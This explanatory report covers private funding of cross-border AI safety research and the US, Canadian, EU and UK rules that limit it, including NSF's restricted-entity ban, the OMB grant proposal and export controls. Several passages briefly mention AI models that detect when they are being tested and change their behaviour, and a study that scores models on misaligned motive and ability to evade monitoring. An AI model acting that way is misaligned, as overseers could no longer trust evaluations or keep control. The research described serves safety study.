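# Philanthropic funding of cross-border AI safety work

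## Cross-border AI safety work and the case for private money

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) includes in the field both technical work, such as getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intended, and work on the norms, policies and institutions around AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the technical research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Several of the risks it describes have already occurred, including largely automated cyberattacks, sexual imagery made without consent, and models that can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour.

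American researchers do most of their AI safety research without foreign co-authors, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Cross-border AI safety work is research, meetings or training meant to reduce risks from AI that involve people or institutions in more than one country. One common view is that government security rules have left this work to be funded mainly by philanthropic funders, meaning foundations, donor-advised funds (accounts through which donors recommend gifts to charities) and individuals who give private money without seeking a financial return.

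### Four kinds of work

Scientific dialogues bring together researchers and former officials from different countries to compare views of a risk and sometimes to sign a joint statement. Since October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held twelve rounds of talks on AI and national security. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private, paid for them, according to Yaqi Li's 2026 China Focus prize essay, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The main product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), gathers senior Chinese and Western scientists. Such meetings are cheap by the standards of research funding. A session usually costs $100,000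 to $300,000, according to *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving.

In joint research, the participants produce a result together. One example is *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Tsinghua, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the University of Cambridge. They wanted to predict "loss of control", in which an AI system goes on operating beyond effective human control. They broke the risk into three factors (a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring) and scored 13 models on them. The scores correlated at 0.84 with how often the same models pursued harmful goals undetected in contained simulations. A study of this kind requires more spending on salaries and computing time than on flights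 and hotels. It may also involve sharing code and data across a border, which can be subject to export rules.

Support for researchers in the Global South covers stipends, training, computing time and travel for people in the lower-income countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. China, which has leading AI laboratories of its own, is a separate case. Bengio and colleagues list safety tests that work across many languages as an open problem. For example, a grant could let a team in Nairobi check whether a model refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Swahili as in English. Li argues in China Focus that neither Washington's efforts to export American technology nor Beijing's talk of multilateral frameworks serves countries in the Global South well.

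International networks are standing arrangements among many countries, and the largest scientific one regularly reviews the evidence on AI risks. Its latest review is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Over 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The British government commissioned the report, and its secretariat is inside the UK AI Security Institute (IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*). That institute is one of several AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Private donors, by contrast, paid for the Brookings-Tsinghua talks.

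### Why a government may pay too little

Economists have a standard reason, unrelated to security, to expect governments to underfund this work as a public good, meaning something that everyone can use and that one person's use does not diminish. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and disease eradication as international examples, and argue that much of the knowledge from safety research is also a public good. Once a laboratory publishes a better way to detect deception in a model, developers everywhere can adopt it.

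Suppose such a method costs 10 to develop and is worth 4 to each of five countries. Its total value is 20, twice its cost, so it is worth developing for the world as a whole. But any government that pays for it alone ends up 6 worse off, so none of the five develops it. Within one country, the usual remedy is a public grant. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for public grants for exploratory safety research, because its costs come early and its benefits spill over to others. But countries have no common treasury that could fund such a grant.

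The example leaves out two ways around the problem. One is that countries differ in size, and a large one may gain enough to pay the whole cost itself. If the total gain stays at 20, but one large country gains 12 and the other four gain 2 each, the large country can pay the full 10 and still come out 2 ahead, while the others benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may sometimes play this role in AI safety. They add that great powers acting alone could also worsen the race between them.

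Countries can also share the cost. If all five pay 2, each gains 2. But a country gains more by staying out if the others still pay. When four countries pay 2.5 each, they gain 1.5 apiece and the fifth gains the full 4. The project is worthwhile for as few as three countries, each paying about 3.3 for a benefit of 4, so up to two can hold back in the hope that the others will go ahead. Agreements sometimes overcome this problem. Bucknall and colleagues point to the International Space Station and the fusion project ITER, for which rival powers pooled money and expertise. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects proposals for something similar in AI, including a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory".

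A country can also keep some safety work to itself. Blomquist and colleagues observe that methods that make a system safer often make it more capable too, and that states may withhold them to gain an advantage. A withheld method is no longer a public good in the economist's sense, even if the safety it would bring to everyone still is.

A donor who counts benefits in every country equally would see 20 in benefits for a cost of 10 and have reason to fund the method. This is the economic case for private money, though donors can wait for one another just as governments do. The five countries in the example would underfund the method even if they were all close allies with no export controls among them. Low government spending on cross-border work therefore does not by itself show that security rules are the cause, as the popular explanation holds.

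### The vocabulary of the rules

Research security means government rules intended to stop publicly funded research from benefiting rival states. Many of these rules are conditions on grants. Bucknall and colleagues describe guidance that academics should consider whether their findings could be misused, whether a collaborator has military links, and whether the collaborator is on a sanctions list.

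An export control is a legal limit on sending particular goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or people. It may be a ban or, more often, a requirement to get a licence first. The US Commerce Department publishes a list of the items it controls, including encryption software. A restricted entity is an organisation on a US government list that limits dealings with it. The best-known such list is the Commerce Department's Entity List. Nobody may send controlled items to the organisations on it without a licence.

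When conditions on federal grants keep governments out of a project, private money can often replace public money, because the conditions apply to those who take the grant. An export control applies to the transfer itself, whoever is paying, so switching to private funding does not remove the restriction.

Meetings are divided into "tracks". In track 1, serving officials speak on behalf of their governments. Track 2 brings together people who do not represent their governments, such as scientists and retired officials. Track 1.5 includes such people along with some serving officials. These categories overlap in practice. Founders Pledge finds the term "track 1.5" of little use, because participants in track 2 meetings commonly brief their governments afterwards and Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission. Governments can therefore learn a good deal from meetings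 they did not fund.

### The claim in three parts, and its rivals

Li argues in China Focus that research cooperation between the United States and China survived a freeze in relations that stopped official cooperation, because it needs no government budget and foundations can fund it. This is the optimistic version of the common view. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* makes a broader appeal. It estimates that in 2023 the world spent $250 on making AI more powerful for every $1 spent on making it safe, and argues that neither governments nor companies have an incentive to close the gap. Founders Pledge is an interested party because it raises money for such work. Its argument is also about incentives, and would hold even without export controls.

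The claim tested here has three parts: governments avoid cross-border AI safety work; they avoid it because of export controls and security framing (treating AI mainly as a contest with rival states); and philanthropy fills the gap. Any of these could be true without the others.

Evidence that governments avoid cross-border AI safety work would include public programmes that fund AI safety at home but exclude foreign partners, or budgets in which the cross-border share is tiny. Public funding for such work is evidence against the claim. Singapore's government, for example, organised the May 2026 meeting behind the Singapore Consensus, which drew more than 100 participants from 13 countries and had scientists from Tsinghua and Berkeley on the same steering committee. Singapore is weak evidence about the US or China, so the question has to be answered separately for each country and type of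 work. The US government, for example, opened official AI talks with Beijing in 2026 while proposing to bar federally funded research with Chinese partners.

The causal claim is the hardest to establish. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, complains that American policy has moved towards strategic competition. That is evidence of a change in language, but it doesn't link the change to a refused grant or an abandoned project. Timing might help to supply that link. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications and found that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, then split into rival blocs from 2022, which is roughly what one would expect if security policy were driving researchers apart. But Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*,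 found from three decades of papers that researchers in the United States and China have long been diverging in whom they write with and whom they cite. Recent rules cannot have started that trend, though they may have steepened it.

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. This is compatible with the divergence Gallo and colleagues report, because they compare actual links with the number expected by chance, and two very large research communities would have many links by chance alone. Both studies cover AI research in general, of which safety is a small part, and co-authorship is only a rough guide to who funded the work.

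Three other causes could explain the same shortage of public money. Governments may prefer to spend at home, as the five-country example would suggest. Cuts to foreign aid may have removed the budgets that would have supported researchers in poorer countries. Or officials may have little interest in AI safety, wherever the work takes place. Security framing may even attract public money. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods because they were rivals, a precedent that Bucknall and colleagues cite. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, houses the secretariat of the international report.

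These explanations differ most in where they would leave the shortage.

| Possible influence on public funding | Work with China | Work with allies | Work with the Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security framing and export controls | Low, falling as rules tighten | Mostly unaffected | Mostly unaffected |
| Domestic priorities | Low | Low | Low |
| Aid cuts | Mostly unaffected | Mostly unaffected | Falls with aid budgets |
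| Lack of interest in AI safety | Low | Low, and low at home too | Low |
| Security framing that attracts money | Higher for topics such as verification | Higher | Depends on strategic interest |

More than one of these explanations may apply. A shortage only in work with China would fit the security explanation much better than a shortage in all cross-border work.

Whether philanthropy fills the gap depends partly on what would have happened without it. Private grants to projects that had lost public money, or could not legally receive it, would be good evidence that it does. Good projects that nobody funds, or that companies or other governments pick up, would be evidence against. The track 2 dialogues need particular care because they benefit from independence. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to look for non-partisan funders so that neither the American nor the Chinese side suspects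 bias, and the Brookings-Tsinghua talks were privately funded from the start. Donors might well pay for such meetings even if no government had any security objection to them. Private money may also precede public money. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* proposes that foundations use their "risk capital" to set up an international AI body now, while governments are still discussing what one should look like.

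## What government research grants forbid

One condition on US public research money has limited work with China since 2011. During 2026, the White House, two large funding agencies and several members of Congress moved to extend similar limits to much of federally funded science. Private funding avoids a condition that covers only the funded project, but it may not avoid one that applies to the researcher, or pressure on the whole university.

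### The Wolf Amendment

The Wolf Amendment bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies. Congress has put the amendment, written by then-Representative Frank Wolf, into its annual spending laws since 2011.

Congress can clear an activity by passing a law that specifically authorises it. Otherwise, the agency must consult the FBI and then certify that the activity carries no risk of passing China technology or data of security or economic importance, and that it will not knowingly involve officials whom the US government has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The certification must reach the congressional appropriations committees at least 30 days before the activity begins.

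This procedure may stop more projects than the ban itself. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, quotes an analysis that found the bureaucracy "heavily discourages NASA leadership from proposing US-China projects", however useful they might be. A count of refused requests would understate this effect because it would omit projects that nobody proposed.

The amendment can explain very little of any shortage of public money for AI safety. It applies to NASA, which is a space agency, and the White House science office, which mainly makes policy. It also does not restrict multilateral projects. It mattered in 2026 mainly as a model, because the White House cited it when proposing limits for every agency.

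### The National Science Foundation's letter

A university researcher in AI safety is much more likely to apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF supplies about a quarter of government funding for basic research at American universities, according to *NSF's Ban on Chinese Entities Seriously Harms US-China Scientific Cooperation* (Hu, 2026), a hostile commentary in the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

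Until now, federal agencies have judged partnerships with restricted entities one at a time. They check the government's lists when they review a proposal and treat a listed partner as high risk. They may then require safeguards or freeze the award, according to UNLV's guide *Restricted Parties*. On 8 July 2026, NSF announced that it would replace case-by-case approval with a full ban (Quaggin 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). NSF's letter, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (NSF 26-022), explains that the agency no longer considers safeguards sufficient for these partners.

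Organisations would be unable to receive NSF money for research with a restricted entity or anyone who works for one, so a scientist at a listed university could not get round the ban by joining as a private individual. The "senior/key personnel" on an award also could not work with a restricted entity or its employees on the NSF-funded research. For as long as the award lasts, they could not hold a post at a restricted entity or accept research support from one.

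The limit on posts and support also applies to work outside the funded project. For example, a professor with an NSF grant for robotics and a visiting post in AI safety at a listed Chinese university would have to give up one or the other, even if the two projects were unrelated.

The ban's reach within Chinese science would depend on which institutions are on the restricted party lists. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 lists, and accounts of their coverage differ. *Science* magazine reported that they include nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to a summary in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. The American Institute of Physics referred more cautiously to many companies and "some Chinese universities" in *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026). The ban applies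 by institution, and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *General Research Security Requirements* stresses that country of origin alone does not bring a partner under it.

Both the university and the senior researchers would have to certify compliance when they submit a proposal. The law firm Steptoe (2026) warns that an inaccurate certification could bring liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover damages and penalties from people who knowingly make false claims for public money. "Knowingly" includes recklessly, so a university that never checked its partners might also be liable. Whistleblowers can start cases. Researchers already face this kind of liability. Alabama A&M University's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program Certification for Senior/Key Personnel*, on which staff declare that they belong to no such program, cites the same statute.

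The July letter did not define "collaboration". Steptoe thinks it could include joint papers, visiting scholars, shared data and projects with many institutions, and perhaps buying standard research tools from a listed company. The firm advises universities to review NSF applications centrally instead of letting professors prepare them on their own. A professor with a good case for a Chinese partnership might then have to persuade university lawyers before any NSF official sees the proposal.

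It is also unclear whether the ban would apply to existing awards. NSF's present rules on foreign talent programmes suggest that it might not, since under NSF's *Policies and Procedures* the certificates that accompany a proposal apply only to that project. Steptoe also notes that agencies often apply new requirements only to new proposals and some funding continuations, but it does not rule out periodic declarations from current grant holders.

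### The White House proposal

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending from the White House, had published a broader plan on 29 May 2026. With 41 other agencies and departments, it proposed rewriting the Uniform Guidance, the common rulebook for federal grants. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) explains that the new text would have the force of regulation and that OMB's later changes would apply automatically across the participating agencies.

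Under the plan, federal award money could not pay for collaboration with "countries of particular concern", with foreign adversaries, or with countries under US sanctions or restrictions related to national security, defence or intelligence. The US government classes China as a foreign adversary, so the ban would cover every Chinese university, including those not individually listed. Cole Donovan, a former White House science official, told Zhang that the countries under security restrictions might even include allies, because the Biden administration had placed semiconductor export restrictions on 17 EU countries.

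Unlike the Wolf Amendment, the OMB plan would cover multilateral projects. Donovan's organisation, the campaign group Stand Up for Science, warned that one researcher from China in a large consortium could force federally funded Americans to leave it. This could affect AI safety projects such as the Singapore Consensus, whose steering committee included scientists from both Tsinghua and Berkeley. A Berkeley scientist might have to do such work without charging any of it to a federal grant.

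The plan would also stop agencies from making awards directly to foreign organisations, which would affect researchers in poorer countries as well as those in China. Foreign organisations could still receive money as contractors or junior partners on an American award. Under a "domestic-first framework", agencies would ask whether the foreign part of a project offered resources not reasonably available at home and whether it would strengthen American science. Some safety work would do well on this test, such as testing models in a language few Americans speak, which an American laboratory would struggle to reproduce.

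A law or a political appointee could make exceptions to both the collaboration ban and the ban on direct foreign awards. Appointees would also review grants before agencies issued them, and the Congressional Research Service reports that discretionary awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable. Agencies could end an award if they judged it in their interest to do so. An administration that wanted talks with Beijing to succeed could approve joint AI safety research to support them, but that administration or its successor could later cancel the research. Researchers would find it hard to hire staff for a three-year project that could be canceled at any time.

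Indirect costs, the part of a grant that helps pay for buildings, administration and shared equipment, make it harder to separate what federal money supports from what it doesn't. If federal overheads help run a server room, a university may hesitate to let a privately funded project with a Chinese partner use it, even if the private donor pays a fair share. Separate accounts reduce the problem but add work for a small project. Indirect costs were also disputed in NSF's draft grant rules. NSF proposed making their repayment depend on available funds but later dropped that language, according to FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies.

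### What has taken effect

OMB closed its comment period on 13 July and hoped to bring the rule into force by 1 October. It received almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). The *Washington Post* analysed 50,000 of them and found about 88 percent negative, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). The responses concerned the whole rule, which also covered political review and publication costs, so these figures do not measure opposition to the limits on foreign partners. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, asked OMB to withdraw parts of the rule that would unduly burden research. Jim Banks, another Republican senator, was reportedly gathering support for the rule.

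In September, Congress barred OMB from issuing the rule, or anything substantially similar, through 11 December 2026, under Section 157 of its stopgap spending law. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, warns that other agencies are meanwhile writing parts of the rule into their own policies. OMB can finalise the rule after 11 December unless Congress renews the block.

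NSF had copied some of OMB's plan into its draft Guidance on Financial Assistance, the rulebook for its own grants. After more than 3,200 comments, NSF removed the copied provisions in late October (Knott, 2026, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*). *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reported the same on 17 November. NSF kept its ban on restricted entities, which came from its July letter and did not depend on OMB's rule. That letter followed the Pentagon's approach to research partnerships.

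FASEB's comments of 24 November on the revised draft confirm this. The federation thanked NSF for tying the "new restricted-entity prohibition" to specific government lists and welcomed its decision to keep a protection for international conferences and exchanges in which scientists share information openly and reciprocally. A dialogue at which Chinese and American researchers compare views of a risk is therefore more likely to remain allowed than a joint experiment, although the protection might not cover a closed meeting.

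As of 5 December 2026 the NSF ban is still a draft, but NSF plans to bring it in during the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that research organisations are still asking for changes and fear that the ban will discourage useful partnerships and make compliance harder for universities. Neither the NSF ban nor the OMB rule can explain why public money was scarce in earlier years, though universities may already be adjusting what they propose in anticipation of them.

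### The Pentagon's audits

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has gone further than NSF in practice. Under section 1286 of a 2018 defence law, it keeps a list of universities and other bodies that it links to China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, a policy of making civilian research also serve the armed forces. It published an update in July 2026.

In August the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to review their foreign partnerships and end those it considered problematic, or risk losing funding, Hollingsworth (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Pentagon pushes 'zero tolerance' audit on foreign university partnerships*. It gave them two weeks. An unnamed official said that Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins were among the 30, according to *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with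 foreign institutions* (2026). In the same article, Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without offering evidence.

On 19 October the department declared that all 30 universities had dealt fully with the relationships it had identified. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 "termination-related actions", some of which were precautionary and involved organisations not on the section 1286 list. *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes them as more than 80 ended collaborations. The department's phrase is vaguer, since ending one collaboration might require more than one action.

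The audits are direct evidence that security policy ends academic ties. They also show that universities go beyond the published list when their funding is at risk. But the total covers all fields of science, so it gives little idea of how many ties, if any, involved AI safety.

### Bills in Congress

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee, wants every federal agency to follow the Pentagon and NSF. In May 2026 he introduced the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* in the House. It would bar anyone from using federal research money to collaborate with an organisation on a restricted list, or with an individual associated with such an organisation. The bill names 14 lists, from the Commerce Department's Entity List to one on forced labour, and lets the president and three cabinet members add more. A Senate version has a nearly identical main provision.

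The House bill defines collaboration to include joint research, co-authorship, shared data or software, staff exchanges and joint supervision of students, but only where these are part of a federally funded award. It would not restrict a separate project that a foundation paid for. The bill is therefore narrower than Zhang's description of it as blocking work with listed organisations while a researcher holds a federal grant.

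An agency head could waive the ban if national security required it, or if the work was essential to a clearly defined scientific, public health or security purpose that researchers could not reasonably achieve otherwise. Congress would have to receive the justification within 30 days. There could be a good case for a waiver for some AI safety projects, such as one that needed a Chinese laboratory's engineers to help study how its models behave. A waiver would be harder to justify for work that American researchers could do alone.

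An earlier House proposal, the SAFE Research Act of 2025, would have made researchers ineligible for certain federal funding because of their current or recent collaborators. Using private money would not have avoided the restriction, since a professor who worked with a disqualifying partner on a foundation-funded project could have lost eligibility for later federal grants. Congress left the proposal out of the final defence bill that December.

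### The arguments over the rules

Moolenaar defends the rules on the grounds that taxpayers should not pay for work with organisations that their own government has identified as security risks or human rights abusers. A more specific worry is Chinese "talent plans", which recruit scientists who may keep their jobs in the United States. According to R&D World, the FBI argues that part-time members of these plans retain access to trade secrets, unpublished data and US research funding. The FBI's argument supports the limit on posts and outside support better than it supports a ban on co-authorship, because two people can write an open paper together without either working for the other's university.

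AI safety has its own security problem, because a partner who helps design a test for hidden misbehaviour also learns how to build a model that passes it. Everyone else would eventually learn much the same from the published paper, but the partner would learn it earlier, along with details the paper leaves out.

Hu objects that the lists were never meant for this purpose. The Entity List governs trade in controlled items, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies governs the Pentagon's suppliers, and the Federal Communications Commission's list governs equipment for the American market. None of them forbids joint research. Hu describes those lists correctly, but a funder may set stricter conditions than the law requires, and the section 1286 list is about research institutions with military links. The objection is strongest when an organisation is on a list for reasons unrelated to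 research, such as the safety of its telecoms equipment.

American scientists object mainly to the harm to their own work. Steven Kivelson, a physicist, told *Science* that a recent paper of his had relied on computing resources from collaborators in China, and that any practical use of his research was so distant that secrecy would be "sort of ludicrous" (Asian American Scholar Forum, 2025). His argument against secrecy does not apply well to AI safety, where developers can use a result within months. His reliance on collaborators' computing power is more relevant, since safety tests on large models can need a lot of it.

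Britta Glennon, who studies scientific collaboration at the Wharton School, told R&D World that losing a collaborator permanently harms a researcher's productivity. Hu cites a report by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, which found that joint US-China papers fell by 20 percent between 2017 and 2024. The report attributes the drop to a wave of security measures, but the pandemic would have reduced travel and new partnerships in that period regardless of US policy.

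Donovan expects most of the damage to come from caution. He predicts that universities will limit their foreign work and ask for federal approval "only when absolutely necessary". The precautionary terminations after the Pentagon's audits suggest he is right. Some university security officers would prefer to keep judging cases one by one. In Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security*, Tam Dao, who runs research security at Rice University, described an approach based on education and early intervention and called international collaboration "critical to research success". NSF rejected that approach for restricted entities in its July letter.

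### A professor with a Chinese colleague

Suppose an American professor and a researcher at a Chinese university on the Entity List want to build a benchmark, a standard set of tests, that measures whether AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The two researchers plan to share test questions, run them on public models and publish everything. The professor already holds one NSF grant and must choose between applying for another and asking a foundation for funding.

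| Rule | Position on 5 December 2026 | Could an NSF grant pay? | Could a foundation pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment | In force | Yes, as it does not bind NSF | Yes |
| NSF's existing review | In force | Perhaps, with safeguards | Yes |
| NSF's restricted-entity ban | Draft | No | Yes, with limits on the professor's outside ties |
| OMB proposal | On hold through 11 December | No, without an exception | Generally yes |
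| House bill | Introduced | No, without a waiver | Yes |
| Pentagon audits | Complete at 30 universities | Only if the university accepts the risk | Only if the university accepts the risk |

With an NSF grant, the Chinese colleague could not solve the problem by working for free, because NSF's draft ban covers collaboration even when no American money crosses the border. The professor and the university would each have to certify that no such collaboration existed, and leaving the colleague's name off the proposal could expose them to a False Claims Act case. Adding partners from France and Kenya would take a NASA-funded project outside the Wolf Amendment, but it would not help here, because neither the NSF ban nor the OMB plan makes an exception for multilateral work.

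If the colleague moved to a Chinese university that was on no list, the NSF ban and the House bill would no longer apply. The OMB plan still would, because it restricts by country.

If a foundation pays, the collaboration falls outside the funded research that NSF's draft covers. EducationCounsel's *Overview FAQs of OMBs Proposed Regulations on Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) similarly says that the OMB rule "generally applies only to federally funded conduct". But if the new ban came to cover the professor's existing NSF grant, the professor could not accept a visiting post at the Chinese university, and free time on its computers might count as research support. The foundation would do better to rent computing time elsewhere.

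The project would also need to stay separate from the professor's federal funding in practice. A doctoral student on an NSF stipend should not write the test questions, and the published paper should not credit the NSF grant. A foundation that knows about these problems in advance can manage them, though they make a small project more expensive.

The university could still refuse. The University of California, San Francisco, tells its researchers that some federal requirements may affect even unfunded collaborations with restricted parties. If the professor's university also receives Pentagon money, its administrators may decide that one benchmark isn't worth the risk of an audit. A foundation that pays the professor's summer salary cannot replace a large university's defence contracts. Export controls might also apply, regardless of who funds the work.

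### Britain, the European Union and Canada

Canada's rule, the Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, is the closest to NSF's. Since May 2024, the federal research councils have refused grants that aim to advance a sensitive technology, such as AI, if any researcher on the project has a post at, or receives money or other support from, an organisation on a published list. Most of the listed organisations are Chinese. The councils would probably refuse to fund the professor's benchmark too, unless they accepted that testing AI models does not advance AI.

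The EU leaves more to universities and national governments. In May 2024 its member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security, under which funders and universities should assess the risks of each partnership. It does not single out any country. The EU's own research programme, Horizon Europe, is stricter in places. It excludes organisations based in China from "innovation actions", the projects closest to commercial use, and it can limit participation in individual calls for security reasons. Chinese universities can take part elsewhere in the programme, usually at their own expense, so the benchmark's chances of funding would depend on the call.

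Britain has no public list of forbidden universities. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, expects grant holders to check their partners and manage the risks, and the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team helps universities with difficult cases. Many foreign researchers also need clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they can work in Britain on some sensitive subjects. A British professor could therefore propose the benchmark openly and argue for it on its merits, much as an American could under NSF's existing review.

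## What export controls forbid, whoever pays

With a foundation grant, the American professor would avoid most of the conditions on federal money but would still have to follow the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These are the main American rules on exporting civilian items and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them.

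### From item to licence

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to goods, software and "technology", which means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, whether it is in a blueprint or an engineer's head. Anything in the United States is subject to the rules unless an exclusion applies. So are American-made items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that depend on American technology.

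Sending such an item out of the country is an export, whether it goes by ship or by email. A conversation can be an export too. According to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, people release technology when they pass it on to a foreigner in speech or writing, or let a foreigner inspect an item that reveals it. A release inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to the foreigner's home country. An engineer who shows controlled source code to a Chinese doctoral student in Boston may need the same licence as one who emails it to Beijing. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreigners for this purpose.

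Most exports need no licence. BIS keeps a control list of items that need one for particular countries, and an ordinary office laptop can usually go to China without one. The recipient or the intended use can also make a licence necessary. For example, even a laptop may need one if it is going to an organisation on the Entity List, or if the exporter knows that it will help to build a missile.

These tests are the same whoever pays, so export controls can reduce the total amount of cross-border safety work but cannot explain why foundations would fund it instead of governments.

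### Published work and fundamental research

The EAR does not apply to published information, except some encryption software. Anyone may discuss a journal article or share freely downloadable code with anyone, including a listed organisation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also treats drafts as published if researchers intend to publish them and send them to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, other researchers doing fundamental research, or the organisers of open conferences.

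The fundamental research exclusion covers results that nobody has published yet. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology or software that arises from such research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. This holds even if no journal ever accepts the paper, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The researchers also don't have to work at a university, as University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* points out, which is important in AI safety because many researchers work at small non-profits.

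The exclusion covers only the results of the research, so if an American laboratory lends its Chinese partner confidential software to run an experiment, the software remains subject to the EAR. Hardware never qualifies. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California tells its staff that the exclusion applies only to technical data.

Researchers can also lose the exclusion by deciding to keep a result restricted or proprietary, because BIS then treats it as subject to the EAR. This is awkward for AI safety, where researchers sometimes withhold a finding that others could misuse, such as a reliable way to remove a model's safeguards. A team might need a licence to warn a few Chinese developers privately so that they could fix the flaw, but not to post the method publicly online.

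### How a grant can cost a project the exclusion

Funding can matter indirectly, through the terms of the grant. A sponsor may check a paper before publication for confidential information it supplied, or delay it briefly to protect a patent, without affecting the exclusion. If the sponsor can block publication for other reasons, the researchers are not free to publish, so the exclusion does not apply until the restriction ends. A foundation worried about dangerous findings might want such a veto. It would be safer to ask to comment on the paper before publication and leave the decision to the researchers.

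The White House's proposed grant rule would stop federal awards from paying for collaboration with China and certain other countries. Zhang reports that Stand Up for Science, in its comment on the rule, argued that these limits on who may take part would "disqualify" federally funded research from the export-control exclusion. If so, even a project with no foreign partners might need licences before its foreign students could see unpublished technical results, because every grant would carry the restriction. Stand Up for Science expects higher costs, longer delays and many more licence applications.

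The text of the exclusion partly supports this argument. BIS gives "restrictions on participation of non-U.S. citizens or other categories of persons" as an example of a specific national security control. But under the same note, government-funded research with such controls still qualifies for the exclusion once the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish. A team with no Chinese partner would already satisfy the White House's collaboration ban, and the ban would not stop it from publishing, so its results would probably still qualify. The ban also concerns collaboration with countries, so it may not be a limit on "categories of persons", and a Chinese citizen employed at Berkeley might be unaffected.

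The argument is stronger under the State Department's separate rules on arms exports, whose narrower exclusion does not cover government-funded research with specific controls on access and dissemination, but few AI safety projects fall under those rules. The argument is also plausible as a prediction of how universities would behave. LBNL tells its staff that a project qualifies only if they have accepted no citizenship-based restrictions on the team, which is stricter than BIS's note. A compliance office that used this simpler test might treat many ordinary federal grants as controlled.

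Under BIS rules, research subject to national security controls can still qualify for the fundamental research exclusion once those controls are satisfied, but only if the US government funded it. A project that barred Chinese nationals on security grounds might therefore be more likely to lose the exclusion if a foundation funded it than if a federal agency did.

### When a partner joins the Entity List

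The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, hosted an IDAIS meeting in March 2024. BIS added the academy to the Entity List with effect from 25 March 2025. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BIS accuses it of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items in support of China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes.

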